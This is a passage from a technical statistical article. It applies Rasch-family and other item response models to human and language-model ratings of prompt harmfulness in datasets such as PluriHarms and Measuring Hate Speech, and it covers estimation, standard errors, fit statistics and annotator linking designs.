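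Analysts often merge the rare answer with a neighbouring one, so that each remaining answer is the most likely one somewhere on the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol used a version of the hate-speech data in which half of the ten questions had only two answers left. They also found disordered steps in language models' ratings. "Unsure" is a further problem because it may not be a degree of harm. An analyst can treat it as missing, or count it as either safe or unsafe, which leaves only definite judgements in the other category.

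Merging categories discards information. According to a rough formula from Winsteps, going from four categories to two loses as much information as dropping two thirds of the test's questions, or here two thirds of the annotators. The actual loss depends on the steps. In the four-point example, we calculate that merging 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 removes about 30% of the information the first annotator's answer gives about the prompt, and about 44% for the second annotator. Information here is the inverse of the squared standard error, so making up for a loss of half would take twice as many annotators.

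### Cumulative models

Fumiko Samejima's graded response model of 1969 divides the answers differently. Instead of comparing an answer with its neighbour, it compares all answers from k upwards with all answers below k:

ln( P(k or higher) / P(below k) ) = h − t − c_k

The values c_k are cut points and must be in ascending order. Tutz notes that the answer between two equal cut points would have a probability of zero. A rarely used answer therefore produces two cut points that are close together rather than disordered ones. The cumulative probit model has the same structure but uses the cumulative bell curve instead of the logistic curve. The version in *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) also gives each question its own discrimination.

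Merging categories is harmless in a cumulative model, since it only removes a cut point, but it changes an adjacent-category model. In the four-point example, the two annotators' thresholds are 2 logits apart. After merging the answers into "0 or 1" and "2 or 3", the logits of the higher answer are 0.93 and −1.73, which are 2.66 apart. The merged answers no longer follow a Rasch model exactly.

The cumulative model's drawback is that the annotator's threshold doesn't cancel from the full graded answers. For example, suppose prompt A is one logit more harmful than prompt B (hA = 1, hB = 0) and the cut points are −2, 0 and 2. Among annotators who give one prompt a 2 and the other a 1, the odds that A got the 2 are 2.1 to 1 if their threshold is 0 and 1.4 to 1 if it is 3. In an adjacent-category model, the odds are 2.7 to 1 whatever the threshold.

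In the logistic version of the cumulative model, an annotator's threshold cancels at each cut point taken separately, because asking only whether an answer was, say, 2 or higher gives a yes/no Rasch model. But no single total summarises an annotator's graded answers, so analysts usually assume that thresholds follow a bell curve across annotators and estimate all the parameters together. This works well if the assumption is roughly right, but the comparison of two prompts then depends partly on that assumption.

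### A slider from 0 to 100

The PluriHarms slider moves in increments of 1, so there are 101 possible answers. As a group, the annotators used most of its length. As a check, Li and colleagues included three clearly harmful prompts, which had an average rating of 92, and three clearly benign ones, which had an average rating of 7.

The simplest approach is a linear model, in which a rating is an overall average plus a prompt effect, minus an annotator effect, plus random error. Li and colleagues standardised the ratings and used models of this kind, for example with a separate baseline for each annotator when they estimated the effects of prompt features. A linear model assumes that annotators differ only by a constant shift, so the gap between the prompts about circus elephants and household dangers should be the same for everyone, apart from error. But one annotator rated them 1 and 69,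 and another rated them 0 and 24. The assumption also fails when some people use only the middle of the slider and others jump between its ends. The model can also predict ratings below 0 or above 100. Mellenbergh's 1994 version gives each test item its own slope. If annotators take the place of items, the prompt's position is multiplied by a different slope for each annotator. This allows for narrow and wide ranges but still doesn't account for the limits at 0 and 100.

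Another option is to cut the slider into categories and use the models above. *Rasch and Continuous Variables* recommends starting with a few large categories and refining them until the extra detail adds more randomness than information. However, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75, the second annotator's ratings of 0 and 24 fall into the same category, which hides that this person found the household prompt more harmful. Someone who stays between 40 and 60 would use only two of the four categories. Shared steps imply that everyone with the same threshold spreads their answers in the same way, while separate steps allow one person to use the end categories often and another to use them rarely. Cutting each annotator's ratings into four equal-sized groups would use every category, but it would erase the differences in threshold.

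Continuous models keep the exact ratings. *Exponential Family Models for Continuous Responses* (Verhelst, 2019) compares several. Samejima derived one in 1973 by letting the number of categories in the graded response model grow without limit. It assumes an unbounded internal response, which a transformation such as the logit links to the slider's limited range. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021) describes a later form with three parameters for each test item, or here for each annotator: difficulty, discrimination and a scaling coefficient. The scaling coefficient can stretch the ratings of an annotator who stays near the middle of the scale.

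A slider rating of exactly 0 or 100 has no finite logit. Analysts can avoid this by adding a small constant, but the result can depend on the constant they choose. If we add 0.5 to the distance from each end of the slider, the gap between the circus and household prompts is 5.0 logits for the first annotator and 4.2 for the second. If we add 0.05, the gaps are 5.3 and 6.5, so the second annotator now seems to separate the prompts more strongly than the first. Annotators who often use the ends of the slider would strongly influence such estimates.

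Beta models use a family of curves confined between 0 and 1. *β³-IRT* (2019) gives the equations of a 2007 version by Noel and Dauvier, in which the expected rating follows the same logistic curve in h − t as the chance of a flag in the Rasch model. When a prompt lies exactly at an annotator's threshold, this version predicts that every point on the slider is equally likely, so it doesn't fit someone who rates every borderline prompt close to 50. The further the prompt is from the threshold, the more the ratings pile up near one end. Exact ratings of 0 and 100 need special treatment, and *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) cites two extensions that provide it, zero-one-inflated and ordered beta models.

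Verhelst points out that none of these models separates people from items in the way the Rasch model does. The one published model for continuous answers that did so was by Müller (1987), in *A Rasch Model for Continuous Ratings*, who extended Andrich's rating scale model to infinitely many, evenly spaced steps. If r is the rating divided by 100, its probability density is proportional to

e^( r(h − t) + r(1 − r)δ )

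For positive δ, this is a bell curve cut off at the ends of the slider. Its centre is at 0.5 + (h − t)/(2δ), and its standard deviation before the cut-off is 1/√(2δ). With δ = 10, a prompt 5 logits above the threshold moves the centre from 50 to 75. With δ = 50, it moves the centre only to 55 and the ratings vary less, so a high δ describes someone who stays near the middle. δ can also be negative, which makes both ends more likely than the middle, as for a person who treats the slider as a yes/no question. Müller used one δ throughout, but Verhelst lets it vary between items, and the same change would let it vary between annotators.

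Conditioning on the sum of two ratings cancels the threshold from this model. The full calculation is impractical with many items at once, so both Müller and Verhelst estimate the parameters from pairs. An analyst can also approximate the model in standard Rasch software by using many categories and a simple polynomial for the steps, as Winsteps' *Müller's continuous rating scale model CRSM* explains. *Percentages with Continuous Rasch Models* warns that the ratings alone do not determine the function, so the polynomial is the analyst's assumption.

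Verhelst also tested whether continuous answers are worth the effort. In Amsterdam, 237 psychology students in 1990 marked on a 5.7 cm line how well adjectives described them, and 1,064 students in the next three years answered on a five-point scale. For seven adjectives about extraversion, the estimated positions from the two formats correlated at 0.85. The line gave more information about most students. Nobody used both formats, so the comparison assumes that the two groups were equally extraverted and equally varied. In a separate calculation, 64 categories were almost as informative as a continuous scale, so PluriHarms would lose little information if its slider had fewer positions.

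One compromise is to divide the slider into an odd number of categories and give each annotator one extra parameter for how strongly they prefer the middle. Tutz describes a partial credit model that does this. On a five-point scale, the parameter u adds 1.5u, 0.5u, −0.5u and −1.5u to the four logits. Suppose the steps are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a prompt lies exactly at the annotator's threshold. The annotator then chooses the middle answer 40% of the time if u = 0 and 56% of the time if u = 1. If u = −1, all five answers are equally likely. The average answer is the same in all three cases, so the model can separate a preference for the middle or the ends from a different threshold. For PluriHarms, this would mean estimating two numbers per annotator, rather than a full set of steps, from about 150 ratings.

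## How precisely can 100 annotators place a prompt?

A yes/no version of PluriHarms would have 150 harmfulness values and 100 thresholds. Fixing the zero point leaves 249 numbers to estimate from almost 15,000 answers. The most direct method is joint maximum likelihood, which finds the harmfulness values and thresholds that make the observed answers most probable. At the solution, the expected number of flags equals the actual number for every prompt and every annotator.

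Even with unlimited annotators, this method's estimates converge to the wrong values, a flaw statisticians call inconsistency. Each new annotator adds a new threshold, which the analyst must estimate from that person's answers alone. The errors in the thresholds therefore never average out, and they distort the distances between prompts. Neyman and Scott described the problem in 1948 for a different model, and Ghosh (1995), in *Inconsistent maximum likelihood estimators for the Rasch model*, proved that the Rasch model has it too.

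The earlier example with 100 annotators and two prompts shows how this happens. Thirty people flagged only A and 10 flagged only B, so the cancellation gave a distance of ln 3, or 1.10 logits. The joint method gives everyone who flagged exactly one prompt a threshold midway between A and B, because that is the only point where the two probabilities add up to one flag. Prompt A then lies half the distance above these annotators' threshold. Since 30 of the 40 flagged A, half the distance must be ln 3, and the whole distance is 2.20 logits. It would still be 2.20 with 3,000 and 1,000 annotators instead of 30 and 10. *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling* (Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh, 2022) recounts Andersen's 1973 proof that the joint method always doubles the distance when there are two items.

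The distortion shrinks as each annotator rates more prompts. Wright and Douglas found in 1977 that the joint method stretches distances by a factor of about n/(n − 1), where n is the number of prompts per annotator. The stretch is 25% for five prompts, 0.7% for the 150 in PluriHarms and 0.3% for the 350 conversations in DICES-350. Many analysts correct for it by multiplying the estimates by (n − 1)/n. In *Correcting Unconditional Parameter Estimates in the Rasch Model for Inconsistency*, Jansen, van den Wollenberg and Wierda object that this correction is exact only for two items, and that Wright and Douglas had tested it only with item difficulties spread symmetrically around their average. The objection matters when each annotator rates five prompts, but with 150 the stretch moves a prompt that is 3 logits from the average by only 0.02 logits.

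### Three ways around the problem

Conditional maximum likelihood uses the cancellation directly. The analyst takes each annotator's number of flags as given, estimates the harmfulness values without the thresholds, and then estimates the thresholds. The first step sums over every way an annotator could have placed that number of flags. Someone who flagged 75 of 150 prompts could have placed them in about 9 × 10⁴³ ways, but recursive formulas make the sum manageable. Yang and Ma avoid the sum by randomly splitting each annotator's answers into separate pairs and comparing the two prompts in each pair. They repeat this with new random pairs and average the results.

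In marginal maximum likelihood, the analyst assumes that the thresholds follow some distribution, usually a normal curve, and averages over it. The analyst then estimates only the harmfulness values and the shape of the curve. However, the assumed curve may be wrong. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* (Robitzsch, 2021) tested this method and many others on 1,000 simulated datasets in each of 192 conditions. In one condition, 250 people answered 10 questions of widely varying difficulty. When abilities followed a normal curve, the average bias of the question difficulties was 0.014 logits with both the marginal and the conditional method. When a fifth of the people formed a separate group 2.5 logits below the rest, the bias rose to 0.070 with the marginal method but only to 0.016 with the conditional one. A panel with a minority of much stricter annotators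 would have a similar split in its thresholds.

A Bayesian hierarchical model adds a second curve, for the harmfulness of the prompts, and usually some loose assumptions about how wide both curves are. These assumptions, called priors, pull each estimate towards the average. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger when there is less data. If the prompts' true positions have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits around zero, a prompt estimated at +2 would move to about 1.95 with a standard error of 0.25, and to about 1.5 with a standard error of 0.89.

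With 100 annotators and 150 prompts, the choice of estimation method matters much less than in short tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory* that the joint and marginal likelihoods approach each other when there are many people and many items. Robitzsch found only small differences between methods with 30 questions, even when the assumed curve was wrong.

Conditional likelihood is the natural first choice for a complete yes/no table because it needs no assumption about the panel. According to *On the sampling interpretation of confidence intervals and hypothesis tests* (1996), the confidence intervals from this method are valid for both a fixed group of people and a random sample. But PluriHarms is not quite complete, and its 275 "Unsure" answers probably cluster on certain prompts. Robitzsch expects ordinary conditional estimation to fail when missing answers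 are related to people's other answers, so a marginal or Bayesian model seems safer for PluriHarms. A Bayesian model also handles graded ratings and unanimous prompts most easily.

### The standard error of a prompt

Suppose we know the annotators' thresholds and want to place one prompt. If p is an annotator's chance of flagging it, the logistic curve has a slope of p(1 − p) at that point. Raising the prompt's harmfulness by a small amount therefore raises the expected number of flags by that amount times the sum of p(1 − p) over all annotators. The actual number of flags also varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the same sum. Dividing the chance variation by the slope gives the standard error:

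SE(h) = 1 / √( sum of p(1 − p) over annotators )

| Annotators | Chance that each flags the prompt | Sum of p(1 − p) | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

A hundred annotators place a borderline prompt more than three times as precisely as one that nearly all of them flag. The standard error of a percentage, by contrast, is smallest near 0 and 100. Close to 100%, a small change in the percentage corresponds to a large change in logits.

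The table assumes that all annotators have the same threshold. If thresholds vary, some annotators are almost certain to flag a borderline prompt and others are almost certain not to, so their answers add little information about how harmful it is. For a prompt in the middle of the panel, we calculate a standard error of 0.22 if the thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and 0.26 if they have a standard deviation of 2.

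The annotators' thresholds are also estimates, which adds error. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of this extra error depends on where the analyst puts the zero. If the analyst sets the average threshold to zero, the formula above still holds in large tables. If the analyst instead sets one annotator's threshold to zero, the uncertainty in that threshold enters every other estimate. If that annotator rated 150 borderline prompts, the 0.20 in the first row would rise to 0.26.

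A panel's average threshold is also an estimate of the pool's average. If thresholds in the pool have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the mean of a random panel of 100 typically differs from the pool's mean by 0.1 logits. This error shifts all prompts together, so the distances between them don't change. A prompt's position relative to the pool would have a standard error of about 0.24 instead of 0.22.

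When we compare two prompts, the errors in both estimates combine. If two borderline prompts each have a standard error of 0.22 logits, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.31, so they need to be roughly 0.6 logits apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a panel whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit, that is about the difference between a prompt that 50% of annotators flag and one that 62% flag. The prompts in PluriHarms come mostly from the middle levels of harm, and many are probably closer together than that.

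Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, turned the formula into a rule of thumb. With N people, the standard error of an item is usually between 2/√N and 3/√N, or between 0.2 and 0.3 logits for 100 people. He concludes that about 100 people are enough to place most items within half a logit with 95% confidence, and about 150 with 99% confidence. Wright and Tennant (1996), in *Sample Size Again*, give 200 for 99% confidence. Linacre also recommends at least eight answers of each kind before trusting a position to within a logit. If eight of 100 annotators flag a prompt, its standard error is 0.37 logits, so the 99% range is just under a logit either way.

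The same formula gives the precision of an annotator's threshold if we sum over prompts. The standard error is 0.16 for an annotator who rates 150 borderline prompts and 0.11 for one who rates 350. Real prompts vary in harmfulness, so the actual errors are somewhat larger. Both datasets are still better suited to placing annotators than prompts, because they have more prompts than annotators.

Graded ratings improve on all these figures. The variance of the answer replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. A hundred annotators like the first one in the earlier four-point example would place that prompt with a standard error of 0.13.

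### Prompts that everyone flags

A prompt that all 100 annotators flag has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, because a higher harmfulness value always makes the observed answers more probable. If all thresholds are zero, for example, the chance of 100 flags out of 100 is 51% at a harmfulness of 5, 91% at 7, and 99.5% at 10. Similarly, there is no finite estimate for the harmfulness of a prompt that nobody flags, or for the threshold of an annotator who flags everything or nothing.

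We can still conclude that such a prompt lies far above most annotators' thresholds, but we need an extra assumption to give it an exact position. One of Robitzsch's methods moves each total slightly away from the lowest and highest possible values before estimation. Applied to prompts, it could turn 100 flags into 99.76 or 99.5, depending on a constant that the analyst picks. With all thresholds at zero, a total of 99.76 would place the prompt at 6.0, and 99.5 would place it at 5.3. A Bayesian model is just as sensitive to the choice of prior. If the prior for harmfulness is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5, the most probable position is 4.0. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 5.2.

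Some analysts exclude extreme cases. In his Council of Europe chapter, Eckes set aside 18 examinees, nine who had received the lowest mark on every criterion and nine who had received the highest. For safety labels, this would remove the prompts that annotators agree on most. It is better to keep them and report them as lying beyond the measurable range. Nearly unanimous prompts can be measured, but less precisely. With all thresholds at zero, a prompt flagged by 98 of 100 annotators is at 3.9 logits and one flagged by 99 is at 4.6, so a single annotator who misreads the instructions can move a prompt by 0.7 logits.

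### Separation reliability

Each prompt has its own standard error, but separation reliability describes the whole set. It is the share of the variance in the estimated positions that comes from real differences between prompts rather than from error.

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The analyst finds the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. Reliability is the true variance divided by the variance of the estimates. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 logits and the typical standard error is 0.25, the reliability is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.0625), or about 0.97. With five annotators and a standard error of 0.89, it would be about 0.74.

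Reliability depends on how much the prompts in the set differ in harmfulness. If their true standard deviation were only 0.5 logits, the same error of 0.25 would give a reliability of 0.80, although each prompt would be placed just as precisely. A dataset of borderline prompts will therefore have lower reliability than one that mixes weather questions with requests for bomb-making instructions.

For annotators, a high separation reliability means that their thresholds differ by far more than the errors in estimating them, not that they agree. Eckes found a value of 0.98 for his 18 exam raters. If all the raters had been equally strict, the value would have been close to zero.

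High reliability also doesn't show that a panel is right. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate many-facet models to the ratings that eight humans and 17 language models gave the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. Reliability was 0.859 for the humans and 0.948 for the language models. But the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, so the panels were reliably measuring partly different things.

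### Infit and outfit

Two further statistics, called infit and outfit, show whether a single prompt or annotator follows the model. Both compare each answer x (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) with its predicted probability p:

outfit = average of (x − p)² / (p(1 − p))

infit = sum of (x − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

The average and the sums run over prompts for an annotator and over annotators for a prompt. Both statistics should be close to 1. Values above 1 mean the answers are more erratic than the model predicts, and values below 1 mean they are more regular. Eckes reports two common acceptable ranges, 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.7 to 1.3, and notes that the choice depends partly on the stakes.

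Outfit reacts strongly to a few surprising answers. If someone flags a prompt that they had a 2% chance of flagging, that answer adds 49 to the sum of squared standardized residuals. Over 150 prompts, this raises the annotator's outfit by about 0.33. If the sum of p(1 − p) is 30, the same answer raises infit by only 0.03. Infit gives more weight to prompts near the annotator's threshold, so it is better at detecting a persistent pattern of unexpected answers.

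An annotator who flips a coin for every prompt is easy to detect. If the prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, we calculate that this annotator would have an infit of about 1.8 and an outfit of about 3.1. The usual limits are rather loose for detecting subtler problems. For an annotator whose labels fit the model on 150 prompts like these, chance typically moves infit by only about 0.09 and outfit by about 0.17, so an infit of 1.25 would already be suspicious.

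These checks can also miss a problem completely. If the model predicts a 50% chance that each annotator flags a prompt, (x − p)² is 0.25 whatever they answer, so the prompt's infit and outfit are exactly 1, even if half the panel always flags it and the other half never does. The two statistics can detect a problem with a prompt only if annotators' thresholds vary. They can then detect, for example, a prompt that reluctant annotators flag but those who usually flag readily do not.

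Linacre and Williams (1998), in *How Much is Enough?*, think that fixed limits are of little use. They suggest removing the worst-fitting data in layers and plotting the new estimates against the old ones to see whether anything important changes. The study of news summaries included a check like this, and its main findings held after badly fitting raters were removed. With safety labels, such a check shows how much the results depend on unusual annotators, but not whether those annotators were wrong.

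### Simulations and real data

Simulations can test the formulas because the researcher knows the true values, but few published ones match PluriHarms in the number of people and questions. Tutz's simulation with 100 people had an average error of 0.23 logits, about what the formula predicts, but it used only six questions. Robitzsch's closest condition had 250 people and 30 questions, and random errors would be about 1.6 times as large with PluriHarms' smaller panel. Linacre's article now quotes Finch and French (2019), who concluded that samples as small as 100 can give reasonably accurate estimates for Rasch models.

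An analyst can fill the gap with a simulation. Linacre recommends generating 100 artificial datasets from the fitted values, analysing each one and checking whether the real dataset looks typical. For PluriHarms, this would show how much the estimate for each of the 150 prompts varies by chance alone.

All these figures assume that the Rasch model is true. In *The effect of sample size on item parameter estimation*, He and Wheadon point out that real exam data, unlike simulated data, normally don't meet the model's assumptions exactly. Their results from a large exam suggest that the errors for graded questions can be substantially higher. In *Item Recalibration and Stability*, Lunz and Bergstrom (1995) re-estimated the difficulties of an exam's questions from the answers of only 30, 50 or 100 candidates. The difficulties were quite unstable, but no candidate's estimated ability changed by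 more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. Errors in individual questions largely cancel out over a whole exam. By analogy, a poor fit may affect the estimate of an annotator's threshold less than the estimated position of any one prompt.

Linacre suggests recruiting 10% to 40% more people when the model omits major disturbances. With such disturbances, 100 annotators might give only as much precision as 71 to 91 would without them, and the best possible standard error would rise from 0.20 to as much as 0.24. This is only a rule of thumb, and the loss could be larger if ratings influence one another.

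Comparing groups of annotators, as Rasch proposed, gives a more direct check. If an analyst splits the panel by age into two groups of 50 and fits the model to each, a borderline prompt has a standard error of at least 0.28 logits in each group, and the difference between its two positions has a standard error of at least 0.40. Even if the model holds, about 5% of prompts, or seven or eight out of 150, should differ by more than two standard errors. If 30 prompts do, the standard errors from the whole panel are too small. A single prompt would have to differ by about 0.8 logits to stand out, so 100 annotators can reveal a widespread failure of the model much more easily than a disagreement about one prompt.

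## When does correcting for annotators change the order of prompts?

Correcting for annotators doesn't change the order of prompts in a complete design, where every annotator rates every prompt. In that case, the Rasch model puts the prompts in exactly the same order as their raw flag counts. People who fit the model to get a fairer ranking often miss this.

The fitted model makes each prompt's expected number of flags equal to its actual number. With 100 annotators, the expected number is the sum of each annotator's probability of flagging the prompt. The same 100 thresholds apply to every prompt, so this sum depends only on the prompt's harmfulness, and a prompt with more flags must get a higher harmfulness estimate. Conditional, marginal and Bayesian estimates give the same order (if the Bayesian model uses the same prior for every prompt), because a prompt's total number of flags is a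 sufficient statistic for its harmfulness.

In a Rasch model, the estimate of a prompt's harmfulness depends only on how many annotators flagged it, not on which ones, so a flag from a reluctant annotator counts the same as any other. Models that let discrimination vary between annotators give their answers different weights, so they can change the order of prompts.

A Rasch fit to DICES-350 would therefore leave the conversations in their original order, as long as the analyst counts "unsure" as either safe or unsafe. PluriHarms has 275 missing ratings, fewer than two per prompt on average. If 50 of 98 annotators flagged a prompt and the two missing annotators would also have flagged it, the share would be 52% instead of 51%, a small change next to a standard error of 5 percentage points. Only nearly tied prompts could change places, unless the missing ratings are concentrated in a few prompts.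 For these two datasets, the model adds the distances between prompts, their standard errors and the tests of fit.

The order of prompts before and after correcting for annotators has to be compared using the same scored answers, because applying a cut-off to the ratings can reverse the order even without a Rasch model. Suppose half the annotators place one prompt at 40 on the slider and half place it at 100, while everyone places a second prompt at 60. The first prompt has the higher average rating, 70 compared with 60. But with a cut-off at 50, only half the annotators flag the first prompt and all of them flag the second.

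### When prompts have different annotators

Most datasets are far from complete, so the correction can change the order of prompts. Suppose prompt A has a harmfulness of 0, and only annotators with a threshold of −1 rate it. They flag it 73% of the time. Prompt B is more harmful, at 0.5, but only annotators with a threshold of +1 rate it, and they flag it 38% of the time. Annotators with a threshold of 0 would flag A 50% of the time and B 62% of the time, so the raw averages reverse the true order.

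Collecting more labels from the same two groups would only make the wrong order look more certain.

The same thing happened in the German exam that Eckes analysed in his Council of Europe chapter, where most essays had only two raters. One examinee had a raw average of 3.50 from the two most severe raters on the panel, and another had 3.83 from two lenient ones. After the correction, their fair scores were 4.09 and 3.39. The first examinee was ahead by 2.63 logits, with a standard error of about 1.1. Raw and fair scores correlated at 0.96 over all examinees, but 53 of them, or 17.3%, would have received a different final level.

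### How shared prompts and annotators repair the comparison

Suppose both groups rate a third prompt, C, with a harmfulness of 1. The first group flags C 88% of the time and A 73% of the time, which puts A one logit below C. The second group flags C 50% of the time and B 38% of the time, which puts B half a logit below C. Comparing both prompts with C therefore correctly places B half a logit above A.

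With only one shared prompt, the comparison is possible but imprecise. If each group has 100 annotators with identical thresholds, we calculate a standard error of 0.48 logits for the distance between A and B, about as large as the distance itself. With ten shared prompts like C, the standard error falls to 0.33. Adding more would hardly reduce it further, because most of the remaining error comes from the labels on A and B.

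Annotators who rate both A and B also allow a comparison. Among those who flag exactly one of the two, 62% should flag B, whatever their thresholds are, because the thresholds cancel.

Both repairs assume that each annotator's threshold is the same for every prompt. If C is about violence and the second group is reluctant to flag violence but not drugs, C gives the wrong correction for prompts about drugs. The shared prompts should therefore cover the same kinds of content as the rest.

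Annotators also have to disagree about the prompts that link the two groups. If everyone in both groups flags C, its distance from A and B has no finite estimate, so C can't link the groups. A question about the weather in Seattle would also be useless as a link between yes/no labels, because no one would flag it.

### Groups that share nothing

A design can be drawn as a graph with a point for each prompt and each annotator, and a line from annotator to prompt for each rating. If the lines lead from any point to any other, the design is connected and all prompts can be compared.

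In a disconnected design, each connected part has its own arbitrary zero point, so infinitely many solutions fit the ratings equally well. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that the software will still print one of them. Only the distances within each connected part of that solution are meaningful.

A single rater can link all the others in a design. In the German exam, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those 102 ratings, about 5% of the total, the other raters would have split into separate groups of seven, eight and two.

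If it's too late to collect more ratings, the analyst has to add an assumption. Winsteps describes three that carry over to prompts:

- The two sets of prompts are equally harmful on average.
- The two groups of annotators have the same average threshold. Fixing a group's average in this way is known as group anchoring.
- One prompt from each set, chosen by experts, has the same harmfulness.

The manual suggests trying more than one of these assumptions to see which gives sensible results. This offers limited protection, because the true difference between two prompts can lie outside the range of results. For A and B, the first assumption makes the prompts equal and the second puts A 1.5 logits above B, but B is actually half a logit above A.

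Winsteps' *Subsets* explains that random assignment justifies group anchoring because randomly formed groups should have similar averages. Larger groups should have more similar averages than smaller ones. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the averages of two random groups of 50 typically differ by 0.2 logits, while those of two random groups of five typically differ by 0.63.

*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested group anchoring in simulations and on 13 raters' marks for 75 high-school musical performances. Its estimates for students agreed with those from a fully connected design about as well as estimates from partly connected designs did, especially in larger samples. Its estimates for raters were less stable. Group anchoring therefore seems easier to justify for ranking prompts than for studying annotators.

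### The reference comments in Measuring Hate Speech

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is an example of a very large dataset that was linked on purpose. Its 11,143 annotators each labeled only 26 of its 50,070 comments, so 99.95% of the possible annotator-comment pairs are empty. Two annotators chosen at random would almost never have labeled the same ordinary comment.

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) sorted ordinary comments into groups of four that ranged from probably supportive to probably very hateful, and put each group into four annotators' batches. Every batch had 20 ordinary comments and six from a small reference set, also spread across the scale. This gave every annotator both mild and extreme comments, which helps estimate thresholds.

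*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference set of 70 comments, ten for each of seven levels from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The 2020 paper gives 80 comments and eight levels. Each of the 70 has more than 200 annotations, while an ordinary comment has about four. Two random annotators share about half a reference comment on average, which is enough to link the annotators when there are thousands of them. Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that the whole network was connected, with an average of 3.6 steps between any two points and a maximum of six.

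This design can also still work after losing many annotators. Sachdeva and colleagues excluded almost a quarter of theirs for reasons such as erratic answers or implausible speed, and the rest still had the reference comments in common. In the German exam, only one rater provided the link, so losing that rater would have broken it.

A reference set also lets researchers add raters years later. Sachdeva and Boudol had language models rate the 70 comments and kept the comments' positions fixed at the values from human ratings, which put the models' thresholds on the same scale as the human raters'.

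### How much overlap is enough?

Published advice on how much linking data is needed varies, and most of it comes from exams. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, a study of clinical exams, cites guidance that 7% can be enough but notes that there is little evidence for this. For an annotator with 26 comments, 7% would be about two linking comments. Measuring Hate Speech used six, or 23%.

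Some results suggest that even a few links between raters help a lot. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark recordings on top of their normal work. The benchmarks substantially influenced the estimates of how strict the raters were, but using more of them did not consistently improve the links. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated raters who shared three, six or eight performances, and the estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher. Sharing fewer performances affected the estimates for examinees less than those for raters. However, another study by Wind and colleagues found that estimates of performance got steadily less consistent as the number of links fell.

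In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) tested Linacre's rule that linked exams should share at least five raters and five tasks. Uto simulated pairs of exams with different examinees and counted a link as good enough if the errors were no larger than for exams that needed no link.

| Simulated exam | Smallest sufficient link |
|---|---|
| 100 examinees, 10 raters, no missing ratings | 1 rater and 2 tasks |
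| 100 examinees, 10 raters, 80% missing | about 6 raters and tasks in total |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters, 80% missing | about 10 in total |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters, 90% missing | about 12 in total |

If some raters' severity and some tasks' difficulty changed slightly between the exams, one or two more were needed. Linacre's rule was too strict for small exams and too loose for the sparsest large one. Crowdsourced labels are usually much sparser than the ratings in any of these exams.

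The arrangement of the links between annotators matters as well as their number. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* arranged 99 listeners in a ring. Each rated four of 198 music samples, sharing two with the previous listener and two with the next. The design is connected, but comparing two listeners on opposite sides of the ring requires a chain of about 50 links in either direction. If all links are equally precise, we calculate that the error in this comparison is about five times as large as for neighbours. A common reference set avoids such long chains. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large set that covers the full range of scores.

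### Choosing a design

Suppose a company can pay 100 annotators to give 150 yes/no labels each, or 15,000 in total. The table shows the standard error we calculate for a borderline prompt under four designs. For the Rasch corrections, we assume we already know the annotators' thresholds from their other labels.

| Design | Prompts | Labels per prompt | Error if thresholds have an SD of 1 logit | Error if the SD is 2 logits |
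|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, plain averages | 3,000 | 5 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| Random assignment, Rasch correction | 3,000 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| 23% of labels on reference prompts, Rasch correction | 3,000 | 3.8 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Complete design | 150 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

When annotators are assigned to prompts at random, plain averages work well. Some prompts still get stricter annotators than others by chance, but the errors don't favour any kind of prompt. If annotators' thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the Rasch correction helps only about as much as adding 20% more annotators. At 2 logits, it helps about as much as adding 65% more.

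The correction also needs no extra labels here. When 100 people each label 150 prompts chosen at random from 3,000, any two of them share 7.5 prompts on average, so the design is almost certainly connected without a reference set. Reserving 23% of the labels for reference prompts would make the results slightly worse than plain averages in the first case and better in the second.

Correcting for annotators helps more when they answer several questions about each text, because a low threshold raises all of a person's answers. With four annotators whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and ten equally difficult yes/no questions, the correction would reduce the error from 0.61 to 0.35 logits. This assumes the ten answers are locally independent, so the real gain is probably smaller. It still helps explain why a reference set made sense for Measuring Hate Speech, which asked ten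 questions about each comment.

A complete design covers only a twentieth as many prompts. It is the best choice for measuring a few prompts precisely, comparing groups of annotators or testing the model itself, but a poor one for labeling a large training set.

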